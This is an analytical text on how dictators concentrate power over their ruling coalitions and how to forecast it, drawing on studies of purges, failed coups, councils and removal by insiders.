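The index shows how much power a ruler has gained, but not how he gained it. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda take it apart again and trace the order in which the indicators appear for each ruler. On the military side, these were the most common ways to begin:

| First military move | Rulers | Made it in year one | Average years in office |
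|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty appointments only | 139 | 84 percent | 9.3 |
| Loyalty appointments and control of the security services | 46 | 91 percent | 12.5 |
| Loyalty appointments and purges | 43 | 95 percent | 8.9 |
| Control of the security services only | 42 | 81 percent | 11.5 |
| New paramilitary force only | 10 | 70 percent | 12.5 |
| Purges only | 7 | 100 percent | 3.7 |

For 228 of these 287 rulers, the first move included loyalty appointments, meaning the promotion of officers for their allegiance to the ruler. In civilian politics, 166 rulers similarly began by reserving high office for loyalists, 83 percent of them in their first year. Only 43 started with one of the other three civilian moves, such as founding a party or taking control of its executive committee.

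A ruler has good reason to start with appointments, because every new government has posts to fill and he can promote his friends without openly breaking an agreement. Those friends can then help him take steps that his other allies would resist. A purge is much harder to disguise, and it gives the surviving officers reason to fear they may be next.

Moussa Dadis Camara, who took power in Guinea in December 2008, tried to consolidate it quickly rather than gradually. Within about a year he had promoted loyal officers, purged others, created a paramilitary group and taken control of the security forces. He lost power in January 2010. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda think the speed of these moves may have provoked a backlash.

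The concentration of moves in year one may partly reflect situations that rulers inherited rather than actions they took. For example, a ruler who takes over a party whose executive committee already approves whatever its leader wants would seem to have made a move in his first year. This is mainly a problem for later rulers, whom the sample includes, and less of one for the first ruler of a new regime.

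Rulers rarely began with purges alone. More often, purges came second, as they did for 29 rulers, whose purges followed their first military move by an average of 5.9 years. The gap varied so widely that the average isn't much use for predicting when a purge will come. Kim Il Sung waited only about two years after his first loyalty appointments, while Deng Xiaoping, who became China's ruler in 1978, purged reformers from the party around the time of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

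Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues instead that rulers consolidate power when their allies are temporarily unable to coordinate against them, which happens just after a coup brings a ruler to power or after a coup against him fails. Her data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003 support this. On her account, a purge may come in a ruler's first months or in his tenth year.

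The two accounts can be reconciled, because early purges do happen, but rulers rarely carry them out without also putting their own people in command. Fifty of the rulers in the table purged as part of their first move, nearly all of them in year one, and 43 of those 50 promoted loyalists at the same time. An opening can matter for other moves as well. Joseph Momoh of Sierra Leone placed loyalists in the army when he took over in 1985, and took personal control of the security apparatus in 1987 after uncovering a plot against him.

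Rulers who purged second stayed in office for 16 years on average, compared with 3.7 years for the seven who began with purges alone. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have been more effective as a second step. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of waiting, because a ruler who makes his second move six years after his first has already survived those six years. Most of the rulers who purged second had therefore outlasted the other group's average before they purged. Seven cases are also very few, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suspect that these rulers were desperate. If so, the purges may have been a sign that they were about to fall rather than the reason they fell.

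The typical ruler puts some friends in important posts early on, then either loses office or goes no further. Of the 287 rulers in the table, 196 never made a second, separate military move. Of the 139 who began with loyalty appointments alone, 96 stopped there. They lasted 5.7 years on average, and their average personalism score was only 0.16.

### Whether early gains lead to later ones

Geddes and colleagues expect early gains to lead to further gains. A ruler who wins the first conflict with his allies gains money, posts or armed men, which help him win the next one. He can replace potential challengers with people who owe him their careers. He should find it harder to gain power where his allies establish collective decision-making from the start. If a council has always met on Mondays and the ruler cancels the meeting, every member knows that something has changed and that the others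 know it too, which makes it easier to organize against him.

To test the idea, they compared rulers who made large gains in their first three years with rulers who made none, again using fixed effects. The early gainers added more than 0.06 points between years four and ten. Rulers with no early gains added less, so they did not catch up.

This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that some rulers may gain power faster than others throughout their rule. A fixed effect removes differences in rulers' average level of power, but not lasting differences in how fast they gain it. Suppose one ruler gains 0.03 points every year because his army is divided, while another, whose army is united, gains 0.01. The first will show larger gains in both years one to three and years four to ten, even if nothing he won early on helped him later.

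The later gain is also modest. At a little over 0.06, it is about the same as the 0.07 that first rulers in general added over those years, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the early gainers include some later rulers, who tend to gain less. There is no sign that the early gainers sped up, and they are better described as continuing to gain power at a slower pace.

The index can't go above 1, so a ruler who has already gained a lot has less room to rise, which may hide some of the effect. In the other direction, once a ruler or a close ally has founded a new support party, coders mark that indicator, one of eight, as present for the rest of his time in office. An early gain of this kind will look permanent even if he later loses control of the party.

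Better evidence would come from rulers who gained an advantage partly by luck. Failed coups come closer to providing it, since a plot's success can depend on accidents. Koga found that purges tend to follow both successful and failed coups, which supports part of the argument, that rulers take more power when their allies are less able to resist. But this finding doesn't show how long the advantage lasts, and rulers who survive coups may have been stronger to begin with.

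A forecaster can reasonably treat an early gain in power as a warning of more to come, whatever the cause. The evidence that blocking the first gain would prevent later ones is weaker.

### Early scores and length of rule

Rulers who are powerful early also stay in office longer. Geddes and colleagues compared first rulers whose scores in their first three years were in the top third with those in the bottom third. The high scorers stayed in office for an average of 14.7 years (median 11.5), and the low scorers for 7.8 (median 4).

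Every ruler in this comparison had lasted at least three years, because Geddes and colleagues grouped rulers by their scores from their first three years. Subtracting those years shows more clearly what an early score predicts. The median high scorer ruled for another 8.5 years, and the median low scorer for only one more. The average for low scorers is much higher than their median because a minority of them ruled for a very long time.

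The three-year condition also leaves out rulers who grabbed power and quickly fell. Camara made every military move on the list but was gone in about thirteen months, so he appears in neither group. A bid for power in the first year is more dangerous than these averages imply if many rulers like him provoked their own removal, but safer if rulers who made no such bid fell even more often. We can't tell which from this comparison, because it leaves out everyone who fell within three years.

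It also doesn't show that personal power keeps a ruler in office. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's review of earlier research mentions oil income, which lets a ruler pay supporters without sharing power, and backing from foreign governments, which makes a coup less likely to succeed. Either advantage might help a ruler both concentrate power early and survive longer, even if personal power itself has no effect on survival. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda are similarly cautious about their own finding that rulers who made more moves stayed in office longer. Those rulers may have made more moves because they had more time in office to make them.

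Low scorers may also leave early because their allies planned it that way. Geddes and colleagues note that officers sometimes agree on term limits and rules for consultation before they seize power, and that anyone who wants the top job has to accept them. If the agreement holds, he will have a low score and a short time in office. He leaves because the other officers can still make him, so his departure isn't evidence that he was bad at holding on to power.

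## Which seizure groups restrain their ruler

A term limit that officers agree on before a coup binds the new ruler only while those officers can still act together against him. Geddes and colleagues argue that whether they can depends largely on how united the seizure group was before it took power. If this is right, a forecaster can use the group's earlier unity to improve on the overall rate, which is that 41 percent of first rulers gain power in their first three years. In Geddes and colleagues' data, the rate is 32 percent for rulers who face a party older than the regime and 54 percent for rulers whose army is badly divided.

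### Why a ruler can drop some of his allies

Seizing a state takes more supporters than holding it, because once in office the plotters control the police, the courts, the tax offices and other officers' careers. The ruler has to give each remaining supporter money, posts or influence over policy. He gains by dropping supporters who can't hurt him, because he can keep their share or give it to somebody more dangerous.

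The allies he keeps are also in a weak position. The ruler proposes how to divide the spoils, and they can only accept or refuse. A minister who thinks his share is too small must weigh it against what he would have outside the coalition, which may be prison. Geddes and colleagues take this argument from Baron and Ferejohn's model of bargaining in legislatures, in which the proposer keeps the largest share. They concede that the model describes democratic prime ministers poorly but think it fits dictators rather well.

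An ally's main alternative is to help overthrow the ruler, so what he can demand depends on how likely a plot is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful plot is worth 10 to him and a failed one costs him 20. If the plot succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

When p is 0.5, the plot is worth −5, so he will stay loyal even if the ruler offers him nothing. The ruler has to offer him 1 when p is 0.7 and 7 when p is 0.9.

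Unity raises those odds because it lets the group's leaders bargain with the ruler as a single actor. In a professional army or a disciplined party, people who disobey lose their careers, so the leaders can count on their subordinates to follow them. If the group is divided, the ruler can deal with each faction separately. When he dismisses one faction's leader, the other factions usually gain more by taking the vacant posts than by defending that leader, as happened with the Uzbek clans under Karimov.

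In Iraq in 1968, officers from outside the Ba'th Party led a coup with the party's support. To balance the two sides, the plotters gave the presidency to a Ba'thist, and the posts of prime minister and defence minister, along with command of the Republican Guard, to the other officers. The non-Ba'thists formally controlled much of the armed force, but they came from an intensely factionalized army and had no party supporting them. In less than two weeks, one of them had agreed to join the Ba'th, and the party could then safely force the rest into exile.

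Nicaragua's Sandinista rebels did much the same after their victory in 1979, removing the democratic reformists from their coalition within months. Military plotters and non-Marxist parties also dropped partners they no longer needed, so Geddes and colleagues reject the Cold War view that Marxist parties were especially treacherous.

In both countries, an organized party's unity helped it push out weaker partners. Unity can therefore speed up the first round of expulsions, even if it later protects the party's members from their leader. Forecasters assessing a mixed coalition should judge which part is likely to survive the first few months and how well that part could restrain a ruler.

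### What happened under older parties and divided armies

Geddes and colleagues have no direct measure of unity, so they use two proxies from before the group took power: whether the ruler's supporters had already organized a party to contest elections or lead a revolution, and whether there are signs that the army was highly factionalized. They then use the personalism index to compare how much power first rulers gained.

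| First rulers | Gained power in three years | Average gain in three years | Average gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a party older than the regime | 32 percent | 0.053 | 0.089 |
| Without one | 47 percent | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| With a highly factionalized army | 54 percent | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| With a more united army | 38 percent | 0.07 | 0.12 |

All the differences are in the direction the bargaining argument predicts, and they appear early. Rulers with divided armies gained twice as much as the others in three years and about twice as much in ten.

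The two adjustments should not be added together, because they almost never apply to the same regime. About 37 percent of rulers had an older party behind them and 15 percent had a highly factionalized army, but only seven of the 280 regimes had both. If those shares hold for the first rulers in the table, the rate for groups with neither feature is about 45 percent. A forecaster could then start from 32 percent for a group with an older party, 45 percent for a group with neither feature, and 54 percent for a group with a highly factionalized army.

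The figure for divided armies is the least certain because it comes from only 42 regimes (15 percent of 280), which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

These starting points don't measure how often one person ends up ruling alone. A ruler who began at 0.2 on the index and gained 0.23, the typical increase where the army was divided, would be at 0.43 after ten years, less than halfway up the scale. About a third of first rulers gained power within three years even when they faced an older party.

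### How good the stand-ins are

The army measure relies mainly on the first ruler's rank. Junior officers carry out many coups, but in a united army they usually hand the leadership to a senior officer, because they don't expect senior officers to take orders from a captain. If a junior officer ends up in charge, the normal chain of command has probably broken down. Geddes and colleagues therefore treat an army as highly factionalized if the coup produced a ruler who was a major or below, such as Captain Muammar Gaddafi in Libya or Sergeant Samuel Doe in Liberia. They do the same if an unarmed uprising brought the regime to power, since a united army would have suppressed the uprising or replaced the government itself.

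A leader's low rank is good evidence that the army was divided, but a high rank is weak evidence that it was united. In Bangladesh in 1975, junior officers released General Zia from jail and put him in charge because they feared that the rest of the army would not accept one of them as leader. He soon excluded them, and executed their leaders after some of them tried to oust him. Rank alone would place his regime among those with more united armies. If the comparison group contains many divided armies like this, the real effect of division is probably larger than the table shows.

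The party measure has a similar problem, because an old party can still be divided. Paraguay's Colorado Party existed long before Alfredo Stroessner took power, but its leaders were too divided to restrain him much. He used its well-organized mass membership to spy on his fellow officers and to mobilize against them. Anne Meng notes in *Accessing the State* that almost half of the ruling parties in supposedly dominant-party regimes between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the founding leader's death or departure. Those parties probably did little to restrain their leaders.

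Other flaws could make the differences look too large. One of the index's eight indicators is whether the ruler has created a new support party. A ruler who already has a party has less reason to found one, so his score may rise less even if he dominates his allies just as thoroughly. A captain who takes over an army full of colonels and generals almost has to promote his own people, which raises his score on another indicator. Geddes and colleagues measure unity before the seizure, which avoids one kind of circularity but doesn't remove this overlap between a group's starting traits and the index's indicators.

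The percentages also don't adjust for other differences between countries. Many African states had both new parties and newly promoted officer corps at independence, and Geddes and colleagues give this as one reason so many of them came under personal rule. But these states shared other features, such as new and weak institutions, which may have helped their rulers directly. The rates of 32 and 54 percent are still useful for forecasting, as long as the new case resembles the old ones in these other ways. They are less reliable for estimating what would happen if a group became more united and nothing else changed.

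### When a coup fails

The balance between a ruler and his allies can also change suddenly after the regime has begun. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied what happens when a ruler survives a coup attempt, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They argue that a failed coup reveals who the ruler's enemies are and gives him a motive and an opportunity to remove them. Allies who stayed out of the plot may support him because they could have lost their posts if it had succeeded. The threat of another coup is also less credible for a while.

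The personalism index rises by 0.009 in an average year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when a ruler survives one. Timoneda and colleagues' main test compares each ruler's scores in the three years before a failed coup with those in the three years after, adjusting for income, economic growth, oil revenue and military spending. They find a rise of 0.073 using one list of failed coups and 0.066 using another. Both figures are not far below the 0.09 that first rulers gain on average in their first three years.

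The effect is less clear over a ruler's whole time in office. With the same adjustments, the estimates fall to between 0.04 and 0.06, and most are too imprecise to rule out zero.

Rulers who face coups may differ from those who don't, so Timoneda and colleagues also built a comparison group from rulers who lost power in a successful coup. They reasoned that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. They compared 23 rulers who survived a coup with 39 who were overthrown, weighting the second group so that its earlier scores were similar to the first group's. They then assigned the comparison rulers an imaginary failed coup. Twelve months after the real or imaginary coup, the survivors scored 0.06 points higher. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison, but it may overstate the effect if the rulers who later fell were already having more trouble with their allies.

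In the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, Timoneda and colleagues test whether a ruler's score also rises after violence other than a failed coup. After failed assassination attempts that were not part of a coup, scores fell sharply and then slowly recovered. After the start of a civil war, they dipped slightly and then returned to their earlier level. Both results fit the idea that a failed coup matters because it exposes and weakens opponents inside the regime, whereas a lone assassin reveals much less about which generals are disloyal. If any attack gave a ruler an excuse to seize more power, scores should have risen in these cases too.

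The ruler mostly gains control over the army and security services. Promoting officers for loyalty increases most, and purges also become more common. Control over the security forces still rises when Timoneda and colleagues leave out purges, which are an obvious response to a coup. They find no clear increase in the ruler's control over his party's executive committee.

Benin fits the pattern. Kérékou's score rose from 0.23 just before Captain Janvier Assogba's failed coup in January 1975 to 0.65 by the end of that year. In Iraq, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 after a failed coup in 1973, five years after the Ba'thists had expelled their partners. Timoneda and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to Saddam Hussein, who was then the president's deputy, so a high score may sometimes reflect the power of a future ruler rather than the current one.

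Sierra Leone shows that an older party doesn't always prevent such a surge. Siaka Stevens led a party that had won an election before he took office. After a coup against him failed in March 1971, he brought in troops from Guinea for protection, had the coup's leader executed and became executive president under a new constitution. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.58.

The effect of Algeria's failed coup is harder to determine. On 10 December 1967, the country's ruler, Houari Boumédiène, dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council. Four days later, the army chief, Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose faction was losing out, attempted a coup and failed. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.59, but because the index describes each regime as it stood on 1 January, the dismissals and the crackdown after the coup first appear in the same yearly score. Timoneda and colleagues found no clear general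 rise in scores in the years before a failed coup, but yearly data can't rule out a power grab that provokes a coup within days.

A failed coup is a reason to revise the forecast for that regime once it happens, but not to use a higher starting rate for every new regime. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have succeeded, so if allies are reported to be plotting, the result could be either a stronger ruler or a new one.

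### Why councils and parties need a threat behind them

Allies often try to restrain a ruler by setting up a council or party committee that he has to consult. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, use a mathematical model to show when this can work. In the model, the ruler has promised his allies a share of the regime's income. In bad years there is nothing to share, but only the ruler knows which years are bad, so when he pays nothing, his allies can't tell whether he is cheating.

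The ruler's allies can punish him only by rebelling. To keep him honest, they have to threaten rebellion whenever he fails to pay them, which will sometimes bring down a ruler who truthfully said he couldn't pay. A council that lets all of them see the accounts avoids these mistaken rebellions. It also makes keeping the bargain more valuable to the ruler, because he no longer risks losing office in every bad year.

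But the council doesn't punish anyone. That still depends on the allies' willingness to rebel, and an ally who rebels alone will lose. In the model, each ally privately estimates what he would get from a challenger, and joins the rebellion if that estimate is above

ρ(b + r)

Here b is what the current ruler gives him, r is the punishment for a failed rebellion, and ρ is the share of allies who must join for it to succeed. ρ rises with the ruler's own share of power. For example, if governing takes 60 percent of the country's power and the ruler controls 10 percent, a rebellion needs 40 percent of his allies. If he controls 30 percent, it needs two-thirds, and as his share approaches 40 percent, it needs nearly all of them.

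Whether the ruler keeps his promise also depends on his patience. Let δ be the value he puts on income next year compared with the same income now, m the share of a good year's income that he owes his allies, π the chance of a good year, and φ the chance that a rebellion succeeds if he doesn't pay. He keeps the bargain if

δ ≥ m / (m + φ(π − m)) without a council

δ ≥ m / (m + φπ(1 − m)) with a council

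With invented values of m = 0.4 and π = 0.5, the ruler needs at least this much patience:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Minimum δ without a council | Minimum δ with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 50 percent | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 10 percent | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A ruler with a δ of 0.8 would always cheat without a council, but with one he would keep his word in the first two rows and cheat only in the third. If a rebellion had no chance of success, both minimum values of δ would be 1, and no ruler who preferred income now to income later would share anything.

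The Soviet Politburo is Boix and Svolik's main historical example. For most of the time before Stalin's purges of 1936–38, its members discussed and decided important questions together. Its formal rules hardly changed afterwards, but Stalin was by then too strong for his colleagues to remove, and he made decisions with a handful of people he chose. In his last years, as his grip weakened and he was often away from Moscow, these colleagues began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950 alone, and restored formal procedures.

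Boix and Svolik also find that dictators with legislatures stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 for those without. After adjusting for other differences, they estimate that a legislature reduces the risk of a coup about eightfold. These results fit their claim that institutions make power-sharing more stable, but they are poor evidence that legislatures restrain rulers, because a long tenure with few coups could also mean that the ruler's allies had become too weak to challenge him.

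Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship*, is more doubtful that such bodies are good evidence that a ruler is restrained, noting that autocracies had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008, and a legislature 85 percent of the time. Guinea under Sékou Touré had both, and held regular elections, but he used them to increase his power. When he died in 1984, soldiers seized power and abolished the party and the legislature. Tanzania had similar formal institutions, but also had term limits, clear rules of succession and a vice-president who usually kept the post long enough to become a credible successor. Its ruling party has survived four changes of president.

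Meng argues that an institution binds a ruler only if it gives real power to somebody else. A defence minister, for example, can build his own following and give other discontented allies someone to rally around. But this takes time. Iraq's non-Ba'thist officers held the right posts in 1968 but lost them before they could use them.

Rulers are least likely to accept such limits when they start out strong, which is when their allies most need the limits. Meng (2020), in *Why Do Leaders Institutionalize?*, argues that rulers share power in this way when they start out weak, because they have to convince their allies that they will keep their promises. In *What Are the Causes of Regime Institutionalization?* (2020), she tests this with African data, judging rulers' initial strength by how they came to power. She finds that strong rulers, including founding presidents after independence and coup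 leaders, were less likely to build binding institutions. Tanzania is one exception, since it introduced its limits under its founding president, Julius Nyerere.

A coup leader can be strong compared with other politicians, because he has soldiers, and still be weak compared with fellow officers who have soldiers of their own. Meng's finding therefore need not conflict with the view of Geddes and colleagues that most new rulers are weak. It matters here mainly because it changes what a forecaster can infer from an institution. If limits appear mostly where the ruler is already weak, some of the restraint they seem to provide comes from the allies' original strength. Meng also reports that weak rulers who accepted binding limits faced fewer coup attempts and lasted longer than weak rulers who did not.

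### Placing a new group

A forecaster can start with the rate for the most similar type of group (32, 45 or 54 percent) and then adjust it up or down using four questions. No study has measured how much each answer should change the estimate, so the adjustments have to be modest.

- Did the group have its own organization before it seized power? Geddes and colleagues expect groups to keep making decisions in the way they are used to, at least at first. A party that has chosen its leaders by vote for years should be harder to take over than an alliance that formed for the coup.
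- Does that organization enforce discipline? What matters is whether members lose their positions for disobeying it, and whether they follow its orders even when their own faction would lose. An old party made up of rival clans should count as divided.
- Who controls the armed forces? The estimate should be higher if the ruler appoints the commanders and runs the secret police himself. It should be lower if commanders have troops who are loyal to them. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority in order to win a long war, and that this makes later promises to share power more believable.
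- Can enough allies act together against the ruler? They need to be able to talk without his finding out, agree on a replacement and trust one another to go through with it. A council that meets regularly and sees the real accounts helps, but only if its members could also remove him.

For Dahomey in October 1972, most of the answers would have favored a prediction of one-man rule. Kérékou was a major, he had no older party to answer to, and personal and ethnic loyalties divided his army. The starting rate would have been 54 percent, a much better guide than the rate of zero out of three among the country's earlier military governments. But the army had been just as divided in the 1960s, when coups overthrew two military governments. Even when officers are too divided to hold a ruler to a bargain, a few of them may have enough soldiers to overthrow him.

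## Rulers removed by their allies, and how they change the rate

A ruler whose fellow officers overthrow him in his second year has no chance to dominate them later. The 41 percent of first rulers who gain power within three years is probably a share of only those still in office at the end of that period. If so, the figure is too high as a forecast for a new regime. The size of the error depends on how many first rulers fall early and whether their successors gain power instead.

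### Who removes dictators

Most dictators who lose power unconstitutionally lose it to people on their own side. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts 316 rulers who left office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and identifies how 303 of them fell. The count excludes interim rulers and those who left through a natural death, an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

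| How the ruler lost office | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 percent |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 percent |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10 percent |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 percent |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 percent |

The insiders include Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the officers who ousted Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. Insiders are still the main threat when Svolik excludes rulers who lasted less than a year, so the pattern isn't limited to new rulers with a weak hold on power.

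The 68 percent is a share of only the rulers who lost office unconstitutionally, so it is not a ruler's overall chance of being overthrown by his allies. The figure leaves out rulers who died in office, retired or lost a vote, and those still in power when the data end. Svolik's data cover 708 periods in office, and allies overthrew the ruler in 205 of them, or 29 percent.

Other estimates are all well below 68 percent. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, followed 773 rulers who took power between 1950 and 2016. Coups that kept the regime in place removed 83 of them, coups that replaced it removed 66, and rivals inside the regime removed another 19 by legal means, as a faction of Malaysia's ruling party did to the country's first prime minister. Together these removals account for 22 percent of the rulers, while nearly half resigned voluntarily. The highest estimate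 draws on *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), which reports that about two-thirds of leadership changes broke official rules or established conventions. If insiders caused 68 percent of those, they caused about 45 percent of all changes.

The estimates probably differ partly because they treat short-lived rulers differently. Sudduth and Bell's 773 rulers include 93 placeholders, who make voluntary resignation look more common and whom they drop from their main analysis. The figures of 22, 29 and 45 percent are all chances over a ruler's whole time in office, not the risk in his first three years.

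### How allies lose the power to threaten

Svolik's explanation for these removals starts from the problem that no outside authority can make a ruler keep his promise to share power, so his allies have to threaten to remove him.

The ruler has good reason to want more than his share of power, because it protects him as well as enriching him. According to Geddes and colleagues, one dictator in five is jailed or killed within a year of losing office, and another fifth flee their countries to avoid this.

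He also has the opportunity, because his allies can't see everything he does. If he puts a friend in charge of the secret police, they may not know whether he is filling a vacancy or preparing to arrest them. Rebelling over a harmless appointment would risk their lives for nothing, so they will let some real power grabs (attempts to take more power than he agreed to) pass. Each successful grab shifts power from them to him, which makes the next rebellion less likely to work. After enough of them, no rebellion is worth attempting, and the regime has passed from a contested autocracy to an established one. Svolik first derived these two outcomes from the model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009).

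A case with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 7 to an ally, compared with staying loyal, and a failed one costs him 3. If the rebellion succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3

so he will rebel only if p is above 0.3. Suppose also that p starts at 0.5 and that each successful grab lowers it by 0.1.

| Successful grabs so far | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Value of rebelling | Would allies rebel over another grab? |
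|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes, if they notice it |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Yes, if they notice it |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | No |

Two power grabs are enough to end the allies' threat to the ruler. This depends on secrecy. If the allies could see every grab coming, they would rebel at the first one, while they still had a good chance of winning, and a ruler who knew this would be less tempted to try.

A rebellion in the last row would still succeed three times in ten, but the allies have stopped rebelling because they expect to do better by staying loyal. The ruler could change that by making them fear a purge. An ally who expects to be purged soon has less to lose by rebelling. If staying loyal is worth −2 to him instead of 0, he will rebel whenever p is above 0.1, so he would rebel even in the last row.

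### Why sole rule is possible but uncommon

The ruler has to survive every grab, so his overall chance of survival is the product of his chances at each one. Suppose the allies notice 60 percent of grabs and rebel whenever they notice one, and that a rebellion succeeds 50 percent of the time after the first grab and 40 percent after the second. The first grab then leads to the ruler's removal 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5), and the second, if he gets that far, 24 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4). He survives both about 53 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.76).

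A ruler who faces stronger allies needs more successful grabs for power before they no longer threaten him. If p starts at 0.6, he needs three, at risks of 36, 30 and 24 percent, and his chance of surviving all three falls to 0.34, about the same as if each carried a 30 percent risk. Some rulers will decide the gamble isn't worth it and never try. If half do, only about 17 percent of all rulers will reach the point where their allies no longer threaten them. The rest will remain restrained by their allies or lose office on the way.

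This is why Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare but to appear in every kind of dictatorship. The share of rulers who succeed depends heavily on the risk per grab. With three grabs, 73 percent of the rulers who try would succeed if each grab carried a 10 percent risk, but only 13 percent would if each carried a 50 percent risk. Anything that helps allies notice a grab raises that risk, which is one way the councils and shared accounts that Boix and Svolik describe can protect them. In the two-grab case, raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent cuts the ruler's chance of success from 53 to 35 percent.

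Narrowing can also stop because people who expel a colleague can foresee being expelled later themselves. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modeled this, and Gehlbach and colleagues explain the model with a small example. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more power than the rest combined can expel them and divide their share of the spoils, and no one can credibly promise not to expel others again.

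Two people can't share power for long under these rules, because the stronger will expel the weaker. Three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can share it. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he would be expelled next. If a fourth person joins with a power of 10, the original three can expel him because their combined power is 12. They do so, even though he is the strongest, because they will be safe from one another afterwards.

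Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, whom the other members of the Soviet Politburo eliminated after Stalin died. In the model, adding a fifth member with a power of 20 to represent Stalin makes the whole group stable, so Beria becomes vulnerable when Stalin dies. The example leaves out the quiet accumulation of power that is central to Svolik's model, but it gives a reason to expect some groups to remove a dominant member and then keep a balance among the rest.

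### Do rulers really become safer from their allies?

If Svolik is right, rulers who last a long time should rarely fall to insiders. This holds for his examples, since a stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. McGovern's *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016) reports that coups account for 78 percent of exits among rulers who leave after one to five years, 74 percent after six to ten, 52 percent after eleven to fifteen, and only 12 percent after twenty-five to thirty. Given the totals above, these shares look too high to cover every kind of departure, so their decline is more informative than their exact values.

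McGovern doesn't accept the decline as proof that rulers gain power. Svolik has no direct measure of a ruler's power, so he uses time in office instead, and McGovern objects that this amounts to explaining long tenure by long tenure. The same decline would appear if no ruler ever gained any power. If half of all rulers faced a constant 30 percent risk of removal each year and the other half a constant 5 percent risk, the average risk would be 17.5 percent in the first year. Five years later, most of the vulnerable rulers would be gone, and the average among those left would be about 9.5 percent.

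McGovern proposes measuring purges directly, by how many cabinet members a ruler replaces. Among rulers who took office from 1990 onwards and lasted at least a year, turnover averaged 17.9 percent a year over their full tenure and 16.9 percent in the first three years. These figures show no sign that rulers purge heavily at first and then ease off once they are safe. But cabinet turnover is an imprecise measure of purges, since a dictator's most important allies may not be ministers, and a ruler who no longer fears his ministers may find them easier to replace.

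An established ruler can become a contested one again when his allies start planning for his succession. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay had one of the more personalist dictatorships in the data of Geddes and colleagues. As he aged, his inner circle began to fight over the succession, and his personalism score dropped steeply in the 1980s. He briefly reasserted himself before a member of the circle ousted him.

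### Rulers who overthrow a whole regime

How a ruler took power may also affect how strong he is at the start. Sudduth and Bell argue that outsiders usually can't tell how much support a dictator has, because everyone around him has reason to feign loyalty and he has reason to exaggerate. Overthrowing an entire regime temporarily removes this doubt by proving that the new ruler has supporters who will take serious risks for him, whereas a change of leader within the regime mainly shows that the old elite is divided.

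Their data support this. Rulers who replaced a regime through a rebellion, a protest movement or a coup were three to five times less likely to be forced out than rulers who came to power through a reshuffle or a crisis appointment. This matters for the base rate because most first rulers who seize power by force belong to the safer group.

However, the protection works mainly against rivals outside the ruling coalition, and it wears off after about eight or nine years. Rulers who had replaced a regime were at first no safer from their own colleagues than other rulers were. This fits Svolik's account well, because the strength revealed by seizing power belongs to the coalition and doesn't protect the ruler from it. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan with the support of Islamists such as Hassan al-Turabi, and later broke with the movement and jailed al-Turabi.

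The estimates also allow a test of Svolik's claim that rulers become safer from their allies over time. For rulers who replaced a regime, the odds of removal by colleagues, relative to staying in office, fall by about 70 percent between the first year and the tenth, while the odds of overthrow from outside the coalition rise about fourfold. We would expect both changes if these rulers were becoming established. But for rulers who took office through a reshuffle or crisis appointment, the odds of removal by colleagues hardly fall. Either these rulers seldom weaken their allies, or time in office is a poor guide to whether they have.

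A difference in definitions complicates the comparison. Sudduth and Bell treat a coup that replaces the regime as an attack by outsiders, while Svolik would count most such coups as insider removals because serving officers carry them out. Of the 149 coups in Sudduth and Bell's data that removed a ruler, 66 replaced the regime. By Svolik's broader definition, then, a ruler who has overthrown a regime does gain some early protection against insiders, specifically officers who want a completely different government.

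Rebels and coup leaders also differ. When Sudduth and Bell separate them, rulers who won power through a rebellion or protest movement look safer from their own colleagues at first, with odds of removal in their first year about a tenth of those for rulers from a reshuffle. The estimate is shaky because there were only 31 such rulers, but it has a plausible explanation. Victorious insurgents usually replace the old officer corps with their own supporters, as Geddes and colleagues note, while a coup leader has to keep the existing army.

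### Correcting the 41 percent

Three years after a seizure of power, the first ruler may have gone, may still be in office and no stronger than before, or may have gained power over his allies. If q is the share of first rulers who have gone and g is the share of the remainder who gained power, then the share of all first rulers who are in office with more power is

(1 − q) × g

Suppose that 30 of 100 first rulers fall within three years, and 41 percent of the remaining 70 gain power. That is about 29 of the original 100, so the forecast for a new regime should be 29 percent instead of 41.

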